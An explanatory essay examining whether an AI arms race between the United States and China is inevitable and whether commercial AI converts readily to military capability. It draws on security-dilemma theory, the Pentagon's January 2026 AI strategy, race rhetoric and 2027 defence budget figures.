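# Is an AI arms race inevitable, and does commercial AI transfer readily to military use?

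## What do the two assumptions say, and how do they support each other?

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, especially in the rivalry between the United States and China. Much of the resulting policy rests on two assumptions. The first, the inevitability claim, is that rivalry between states makes an AI arms race unavoidable. The second, the transfer claim, is that armed forces can quickly and cheaply turn commercial AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, into military capability.

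The two assumptions often appear together. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sent its senior leaders a new AI strategy that described the coming transformation of military affairs as "a race - fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" (Department of War, 2026). A description like that involves at least six separate claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

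### Arms races and the security dilemma

In the plain sense, an arms race happens when rivals build up arms unusually fast, each largely in response to the other. By this definition, a country is not racing if it modernises its army at an ordinary pace or arms quickly for reasons of its own. Scholars add stricter criteria, such as growth rates in military spending. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, traces the idea's prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors tried to outbuild one another's navies.

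The usual explanation for why states do this, even when each would rather spend the money on something else, is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so each has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes to be safer make others less safe, even if neither side wants a war. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy can threaten other states. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid a foreign coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. It therefore threatened Germany whatever the British intended, and when Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against the British.

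A security dilemma is broader than an arms race, since two states can make each other nervous for decades without rapidly building up arms. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, relies on this difference in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that states competing in military AI face a security dilemma, not an arms race.

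The word "race" also covers several different contests. Companies compete to build the best model and win customers, economies compete to put AI to productive use, and armed forces compete to field it. Only the military contest could be an arms race in the literal sense. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) warns that it is tempting but misleading to treat the battle between American and Chinese companies as a battle between their states.

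### What the inevitability claim contains

Someone who calls an AI arms race inevitable is usually claiming, first, that a race exists now. Budgets, deployments and the timing of each side's moves can be evidence for or against this claim, and it could be false today and true in five years.

A further claim is that rivalry causes the race. Military AI could instead grow fast in two countries because of a commercial boom that would have happened anyway, companies lobbying for contracts, or military services competing for money within one defence budget. If those were the main causes, better relations between Washington and Beijing would do little to slow the build-up. Defenders of the claim have in mind a cycle of action and reaction. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), when one state fields or demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and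 the cycle can harden each side's perception of the other as a threat.

Theorists disagree about how strong that pressure is. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the strongest position, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably causes them to compete. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, follows Jervis in arguing that the dilemma's severity varies, depending on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

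The boldest claim is that no feasible policy could stop or limit the race. Even if a race exists and rivalry causes it, this claim does not follow, because rivals might still agree to cap the number of weapons or ban one kind. The claim also depends on what counts as feasible, since governments that would both refuse a policy this year might accept it after a serious accident or a change of leader.

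People can also leave restraint out of an analysis without having argued against it. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built a line, and that if both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. He concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither side might build, and Jervis observes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

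The inevitability claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form, which Scharre roughly accepts, is that states will compete over military AI and will find it hard to hold back. The strong form is that nothing governments could realistically do would change the course of the competition.

### Commercial technology and what militaries do with it

The transfer claim concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a dissertation on defence contracting, calls AI the "quintessential" example and says the Pentagon cannot become ready for AI quickly and at scale without the commercial sector.

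Many writers also class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that the whole economy uses and that improves many other technologies, as electricity did. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) take three defining traits of such technologies from economic history: great potential for continual improvement, pervasiveness across many kinds of use and user, and strong complementarities, which means that most of the benefit arrives only when other things change around the technology. In their example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains in productivity came after plants had reorganised their power systems so that separate motors drove each machine. All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but some dual-use technologies have too narrow a range of uses to be general-purpose, such as aircraft engines, which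 serve both airlines and air forces.

Spin-off is the movement of technology from military to civilian use. HEC Paris' *What Future Spillovers Will Defence Tech Create?* gives as examples satellite navigation, the internet (which grew out of research networks with Pentagon funding) and the microwave oven (whose key component came from British wartime radar). The transfer claim is about spin-on, the movement from civilian to military use. The European Union's defence innovation scheme, EUDIS, calls this "spin-in" and funds projects that bring civilian innovations into the defence sector.

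Two kinds of AI model matter for how that movement happens. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and usually a private company builds it. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, an army needs the company's agreement to use it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run, so a foreign army can adapt it without asking anyone.

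"Military AI" covers a wide range of uses, with office work at the mild end. GenAI.mil, one of the seven leading projects in the Department of War's strategy, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading American AI models. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes other support functions, such as forecasting when weapons will need repair and organising supply lines.

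Other uses are much closer to the fighting. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot programme for software that could pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. It now also draws on radar, mobile phone locations and social media, and it helps soldiers identify and choose targets. The US Air Force is developing AI-enabled drones to fly alongside squadrons with human crews. A single system can also combine these categories. In one entry to a Pentagon contest of January 2026, a company plans to use an OpenAI language model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. The commercial model would translate the orders, which it might do well, but other parts of the system would have to survive jamming and find the right target.

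### What the transfer claim contains

Because the range is so wide, the claim that commercial AI works in military tasks has to be tested task by task. A model's success at summarising reports for a headquarters may be no evidence that a related model would recognise a camouflaged vehicle. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues more generally that success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat. Commercial AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, and the companies that build it operate under the rule of law, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless by comparison.

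A technology that works may still go unused, so the transfer claim also assumes that armed forces can absorb it. That means buying it, securing it, connecting it to older systems, testing it, training people and changing how units operate. The words "quickly and cheaply" matter most at this stage, because few people would deny that a determined military can eventually put a useful commercial technology to work. The factory owners' first electric motors worked, but the owners gained little from them because they had not yet rebuilt their factories.

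The final claim, that a commercial lead becomes a military lead, is about relative advantage. Two rivals could both adopt AI that works well and end up level. Easy transfer can even weaken this claim, because it also helps the rival convert commercial AI to military use, particularly if good open-weight models are available to everyone. A country with the best AI companies gains a military lead only if its rivals cannot obtain comparable models or take longer to use them.

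Lewis complains that discussions of AI tend to jump from the technology to increased power, skipping the many steps between software and outcomes. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is similarly cautious about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the paper, such a system would probably give its owner military advantages, but their exact nature is uncertain and easy to overstate.

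### How each claim lends force to the other

If the transfer claim is entirely true, a government would find it hard to restrain military AI, because much the same technology runs in banks, hospitals and phones. It is hard to imagine a major power halting civilian progress to reassure a rival. And if engineers can turn a civilian model into a military one within weeks, a promise not to build the military one gives a rival little assurance.

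*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a more careful version of this argument, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's work on arms control. Two features of a dual-use technology matter: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far a country has integrated it into military and civilian life. If the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, inspectors would have to see a great deal to be sure that nobody was cheating. A state might prefer an arms race to revealing that much of what it wants to keep secret. AI presents both difficulties, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

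Commercial forces that governments do not control also help to drive the security dilemma, because industry makes most of the breakthroughs in AI, as the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft points out. A state may feel that it has to respond to its rival's technology companies as well as its rival's army.

All this depends on conversion being easy. If conversion takes years of work with classified data, special hardware and field trials, a treaty might restrict some of that work, and inspectors would have something more specific to look for than "AI". Even if conversion is easy, the policy question remains open. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that people cite civilian innovation both as a reason to ban lethal autonomous weapons urgently and as a reason why a ban would be impractical.

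The inevitability claim supports the transfer claim in a different way. If a race is unavoidable, delay puts a country at a disadvantage, and careful testing starts to look like lost time. The Department of War drew this conclusion explicitly in its strategy, which includes the rule that "speed wins". The department tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. It also calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

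Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* describes lawmakers encountering the same logic, in the form of the argument that anything that slows the technology is a win for Russia and China. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts soldiers with doctors. Doctors face legal liability for harm from unfamiliar AI tools and tend to avoid them, whereas even a marginal advantage is valuable in war.

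The inevitability claim supports the transfer claim less directly than the transfer claim supports it. Although a race does not make a model any better at finding a target, it leads militaries to demand less proof before buying, so a government may act on the transfer claim before anyone has checked it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a "purported" arms race to justify faster military adoption at lower safety thresholds. Rapid adoption by one side may then look to the other side like proof of a race. The two claims can therefore reinforce each other even where there is little independent evidence for either.

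### Why either claim can be true without the other

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which Scharre counts among the classic arms races, did not involve transferring commercial technology to military use. Both governments ordered battleships built for war rather than adapting merchant ships.

Electricity spread to military use without a race in the technology itself. Ding and Dafoe trace its spread from civilian industry to wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the control of naval guns. It changed armed forces profoundly, but over many decades, so it supports the claim that commercial technology transfers to military use, but not that it does so quickly. Lewis gives the internet as a more recent example, saying that it led to immense change and that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

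People's opinions divide along these lines too. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre rejects the arms-race label and speaks of an "adoption competition", but he does not advocate going slowly. In a March 2026 commentary, he approved of the Pentagon strategy's focus on speed and named slow bureaucracies and purchasing rules among the real obstacles, while adding that the work of assuring AI systems would have to catch up (Scharre, 2026). Some critics of military AI rely on the transfer claim. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that widely available commercial models can contribute to military surveillance and targeting, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent it.

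## Who says a race is under way, and what does saying so do?

Some of the people who popularized the phrase "AI arms race" were trying to prevent one. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of autonomous weapons. They wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. This prediction was conditional, and the signatories thought governments could still choose not to start a race.

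### From a warning to a premise

Within a few years, Pentagon officials were using the same phrase to argue for more military AI. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes two who apparently disagreed about whether a race had begun. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it", while urging the United States to invest more. In 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's chief of procurement, warned in *Wired* about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China", and added that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it".

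Two early articles from the Center for a New American Security, Scharre's think tank, were more sceptical. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many races among many countries rather than a single race between the United States and China. *Killer Apps* (2019) started from Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". It argued that the race narrative was wrong about the risks of AI and created new ones.

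The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, argued in 2021 that the United States must win its competition with China. Its report ran to more than 700 pages and, as Scharre notes, gave a chapter to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war. The commission expected Russia and China to field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. It treated this as a reason to test more carefully and to warn other governments about unsafe systems, and did not propose that the United States match its rivals' haste.

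AI companies took up the theme with less qualification. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a long campaign by Wang and other technology executives. In February the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence software company, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", according to *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025). In March OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's own submission described a global competition that policy decisions would settle.

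That July, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening declares that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Besides speed, the plan covers research on how models work, evaluations, national security assessments and measures against biological threats, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

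### What the Pentagon ordered in January 2026

In the Department of War strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, writes that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", but the document contains no argument that a race exists. The phrase "the AI arms race" appears once, in an instruction to programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts. The unclassified text names no rival country and cites no evidence of what any rival is doing, though a classified annex may do both. The strategy describes the United States as having a lead to build on and combat data "that no other military can replicate".

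The orders are specific. Each of the seven leading projects has a single accountable leader, who must report progress every month and show users a first result within six months. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow these. Officials who refuse a data request from the Pentagon's digital and AI office have seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

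In the passage that matters most for safety, Hegseth orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. For testing, this could mean removing whatever slows it down or treating testing itself as the obstacle. The second reading seems more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including tests required only by the department's own rules. Hegseth also tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

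According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for defence contractors, this was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the department issued that day.

The intended audience may be as much domestic as foreign. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the seven projects as a way to force change through a loosely connected bureaucracy. In its account, a few demonstrations solve shared problems, such as access to data and accreditation (official approval to run software on a government network), and everyone else then has to copy them. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has justified the hurry more simply, saying that the department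 has historically used too little AI. That could be a good reason to adopt more of it even if the United States had no rivals.

### How Chinese officials describe the competition

In 2017, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. People in Washington cite this goal more than any other Chinese statement, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls it a fixture of practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. The goal shows that China is competing, but it doesn't establish whether China is also arming.

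Much of Beijing's language since then has been about dependence on foreigners. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes how the government treats AI as strategic for national and economic security and, facing American export controls, has made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective. State media discussed DeepSeek in similar terms after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) quotes several articles from Xinhua, the state news agency. One accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Another called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead and left the United States to follow.

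Xinhua's article describes a race, with China in the lead and America behind. Its story of a blockade and a breakthrough is quite different, though, from Hegseth's call for dominance.

Perceptions of relative standing seem to affect Chinese policy too. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that since 2017 it has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China sees its own technology and economy in comparison with others. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are competing along different lines from American ones, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. Outside government, the editors of the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* have contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with a "human-centered" path that they associate with DeepSeek, in a commentary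 translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*

Chinese engineers also use the phrase "arms race". In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu meant a race between companies, and he least wanted Anthropic to lead it.

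None of these statements is about weapons. Hegseth's memorandum would be better compared with an order from China's military leadership than with a news agency's expression of pride in a language model. Comparing American officials with Chinese state media does show that the officials talk more insistently about AI as a race to be won, but it is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army is building.

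### What the claim has justified

In the United States, politicians and companies have used the claim most openly to argue for lighter regulation. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Trump, on taking office, rescinded an order by Joe Biden that had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. A few days later, he told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development, and the Action Plan followed six months after that. Vice President J.D. Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also warned that an America behind China in AI would fall behind "everywhere".

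Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that a country should accept risks to safety and privacy to build the most capable AI before its rival and secure its lead, then regulate from a position of strength. The argument doesn't always succeed. In 2025 a technology trade group called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand, but the moratorium failed in Congress.

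It is hard to tell how much the China argument influenced these policies. A company that would rather not follow fifty sets of state rules has reason to oppose them regardless of competition with China. Officials may likewise have wanted faster procurement for years and found that colleagues couldn't easily reject the race as a reason for it. People used the argument to justify these policies, but the record doesn't establish that it caused them.

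Before DeepSeek released R1, American investors and officials widely assumed that more capable AI required ever more computing power. R1 then reached competitive performance with a small fraction of the computing power that DeepSeek's American rivals were thought to need. According to Liu and Widder, officials argued that efficient Chinese models made energy supply and faster construction more important, although they could have concluded that the country needed fewer data centres. If officials would have drawn the same conclusion from an expensive Chinese success, their beliefs about the race did not depend much on the evidence.

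The language of racing can also narrow choices for countries that aren't leading. The Bennett School argues that it makes national AI policy look like a choice between sides for "middle powers" (most rich and middle-income countries other than the two leaders), when they might do better to find their own place in global supply chains. According to Chatham House (2023), describing AI as a race may be harmless in a strategy document, but governments that act on that description may skip ethical rules when an advantage seems urgent, or keep the rules only as a way to get ahead.

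### How talk could produce a race

A more serious charge is that calling the competition a race helps to turn it into one. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. If officials in Washington believe they are in a race, they may speed up investment in AI. Officials in Beijing may take this as a sign of aggressive intent and invest more themselves. Washington would then see its belief confirmed, and from that point the cycle would no longer depend on anyone being mistaken. This is an unusual security dilemma because the side that moves first is responding to a story about its rival rather than to anything the rival has built.

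Talk of a race can also hide the alternatives. Arbel and Tokson argue that if the only question is who finishes first, common safety standards, a measured pace of development and agreements on military AI all become unthinkable. Similarly, in his 1903 railway memorandum, Nicholson never considered that neither country might build.

Arbel and Tokson also object that AI has no finish line, so nobody can win permanently except by conquering or disabling the competitor. That is a fair objection to the Action Plan, which compares the contest to the race to the Moon. But an arms race in the ordinary sense doesn't need a finish line, and the one between Britain and Germany didn't have one.

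The argument offers little evidence of what China has done in response to American talk of a race. Arbel and Tokson give good examples of one side's progress speeding up the other's, but they all involve companies reacting to one another's products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computing time on a problem before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. DeepSeek would presumably have copied a successful idea whatever anyone in Washington called the competition.

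The distinction in this debate between a race narrative and an actual race goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the risks of both. The possible harms include cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. A country that believes it is in a race may therefore suffer some of these harms even if nobody is racing against it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was much blunter when he returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a long extract reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He argues that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects is still one. In his account, its stronger versions come almost entirely from the West, many of the people promoting them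 stand to gain from investment or permissive rules, and the real race to artificial general intelligence is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

The race that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction is one to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to the lasting dominance that would supposedly follow. The paper leaves open whether there is an arms race in drones or targeting software, since China could have no superintelligence project and still be building military AI as fast as it can.

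In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes how predicting securitisation might bring it about within a single country. "Securitisation" here means moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. Leicht lists several groups with reasons to predict it. Leading developers could use close ties with government to keep out newcomers, and defence technology companies want contracts. Safety advocates may find a Republican administration more willing to regulate a strategic technology than a commercial one. Others then plan for the expected shift, and money and policy gradually move towards security until the shift has happened.

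When Leicht wrote, early in Trump's second term, securitisation was still mostly a prediction. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the budget, and the Pentagon had made no large purchase of computing power. Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, and talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese leadership did not seem much more involved with its AI companies than with its carmakers. Less than a year later, Hegseth ordered the whole defence department to become "AI-first". Leicht had feared this, but people who had predicted securitisation in good faith would also say events had proved them right.

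Liu and Widder have made the most systematic study of how people talk about an AI race. They compared how four sources discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the US government, Xinhua's website, users of the American forum Reddit and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at how writers in each source linked physical things, such as chips, data centres and files of model weights, to political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness.

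Reactions differed most over the chips. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had built to reduced specifications so that it could sell them in China under US export controls. US officials treated the chip as a gap in those controls, while Xinhua treated it as proof that a blockade had failed. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. People on Reddit connected the chip with the share price of Nvidia, which had lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

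Liu and Widder infer from this that claims about a race reinforce themselves. People use them to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. For example, controls led to a weaker chip, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials took its success as grounds for more controls.

The study shows convincingly that officials in two countries drew opposite lessons from the same piece of hardware. It also claims that the commentary is not describing a race that exists independently of it. Differences in interpretation can't establish that, since two governments may disagree about a chip and still be competing hard. DeepSeek is also a commercial company, and people who discuss its software on Reddit or Zhihu don't represent either country's public. Showing that talk drives the loop would require some evidence that different words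 would have led to different budgets.

### Shorter testing and lower thresholds

Belief in a race could do harm even if China never reacted, if it led militaries to field AI before it was ready. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* by comparing AI with nuclear technology. They focus mainly on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped found formal risk analysis and held that experts should estimate dangers while society decides how much danger to accept. He recommended that the risk from nuclear power be no higher than the risks people already accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

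All this took place during a nuclear arms race. Khlaaf and West conclude that rivalry with a dangerous opponent need not mean looser standards, and they object that AI companies, rather than society, now set the acceptable level of risk. They add that terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, have acquired much weaker meanings in discussions of AI.

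A weakness of the comparison is that Starr's limit applied to power stations, and armed forces have always accepted more danger. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. A military might field unreliable AI simply because it is used to taking risks. Khlaaf and West make a stronger point when they ask who sets the threshold.

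Scharre's best illustration of hurried testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. Under what government investigators called "schedule pressures", the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 that condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all. The programme's manager said afterwards that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

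The pressure to cut testing on the V-22 came from a budget deadline, not foreign competition, so the case shows only what happens when a military cuts testing. Scharre argues that a race would add another source of the same pressure. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

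Missing tests are more worrying with AI because the testing methods were already inadequate. A 2019 RAND Corporation review found the Pentagon's procedures "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered a new testing framework with real-time monitoring. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum instead redefines "Responsible AI" under the heading "Hard-Nosed Realism", and orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The new policy is explicitly tied to the race, although a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's approach anyway. To establish whether the waiver board has cut any particular test, its records would be much better evidence than the memorandum's tone.

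### Separating talk from rivalry

Those who say a race is under way reply that people talk about one because the rivalry is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded part of this in 2018, writing that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions. FPRI describes Chinese state projects, competitions and procurement channels that repeatedly turn civilian AI into military capability and then spread it through contracts and experiments. Events in Ukraine are even harder to attribute to rhetoric, since both armies there use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and soldiers under fire will copy a weapon that works whether or not anyone talks about a race.

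The existence of real programmes does not settle whether a race is under way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether current developments are "a real arms race or ordinary modernization", but judges that arms-race dynamics are likely to intensify. Spending figures bear on that question, but the cause of the spending is harder to establish. At present, there is much better evidence that race talk has shaped American policy than that it has changed China's.

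The order of events would help show whether talk or rivalry drives the build-up. If talk does, new programmes should follow changes in what the other side says, even when its forces have not changed. If rivalry does, they should follow new weapons and deployments. The record so far is mixed. Beijing announced its 2030 goal before Griffin, Roper or the commission spoke, and Schumer called DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" only after the model had appeared. But Hegseth cited no new Chinese system in his memorandum.

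Internal documents would be better evidence than speeches. If Chinese planners justify a programme by citing American slogans or strategy papers, that would support Arbel and Tokson, while citing particular American weapons would support the defenders. The same test applies to the Pentagon's classified annex. If the documents on both sides are mostly about budgets, bureaucratic delay and what companies have to sell, then the causes are mainly domestic and neither explanation is right.

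A change of tone between the two governments would provide another test. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and he and Trump were due to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen in November. If official language softens over the next few years while military programmes keep growing at the same rate, talk of a race was probably never the main cause of their growth.

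## Is there an AI arms race by the measures scholars use?

Scholars have usually identified arms races by the growth of military spending. The best-known test comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, whose 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation* examined whether disputes between states in an arms race were more likely to end in war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* sets out his criteria. Two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and their rivalry, rather than domestic forces, must cause the increase. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

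Other scholars use different criteria. Paul Diehl, in a 1983 reply to Wallace, looked for growth of at least 8 percent a year on both sides for three years. Colin Gray's 1971 definition requires adversaries to be "increasing or improving" their weapons rapidly, taking account of what the other side is doing, but sets no numerical threshold.

*The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), by Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, uses a scale rather than a yes-or-no test. Its term "arms dynamic" covers all the pressures that lead states to acquire armed forces and to change the size and quality of the forces they have. Arms races are the most intense form of this dynamic, and routine upkeep is the mildest. The United States and China are certainly somewhere on that scale, so the useful question is how intense their competition is and whether it is intensifying. The drawback is that two people can disagree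 about where the same build-up falls.

### Scharre's spending test

When Scharre applied Wallace's criteria in 2021, he accepted that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but he thought the claim of an AI arms race failed on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget of over $700 billion, or roughly 0.7 percent. Scharre called such estimates crude, since nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles, but he thought the sum was far too small for any reasonable correction to change his conclusion.

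The 0.7 percent figure is a share of spending, while Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, so the two can't be compared directly. If the rest of a $700 billion budget grew by a normal 5 percent, AI spending would have to rise by about $35 billion, to eight times its level, in a single year to push total growth to 10 percent. Nothing like that was happening in 2020. But a small share doesn't show that AI spending is growing slowly, because it could double every year for some time before it noticeably raised total growth.

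### What the Pentagon requested for 2027

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is the obvious candidate for a new test. The Pentagon set it up in 2025 to find, test and connect drones and other autonomous systems, and it absorbed Replicator, an earlier drone programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070 percent, for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

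The requested sum is about 3.6 percent of the administration's $1.5 trillion defence request, five times the share that Scharre found for AI. It is also large enough to matter under Wallace's criteria. The increase for this one group would have raised total spending by about 6.5 percent, measured against the $838.7 billion base budget in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. If Congress had agreed, Scharre's argument from size would no longer hold.

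Much of the money would not buy AI, though. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the drone request and lists other AI spending separately. The first five rows below make up the drone programme. Shares are calculated against the department's $1,450 billion request, which is slightly smaller than the $1.5 trillion for national defence as a whole.

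| Item in the 2027 request | Billions of dollars | Share of department's request |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and other uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 1.2% |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | 1.0% |
| Logistics for autonomous operations | 13.5 | 0.9% |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
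| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| Extra money for the AI strategy's leading projects | 0.5 | less than 0.1% |

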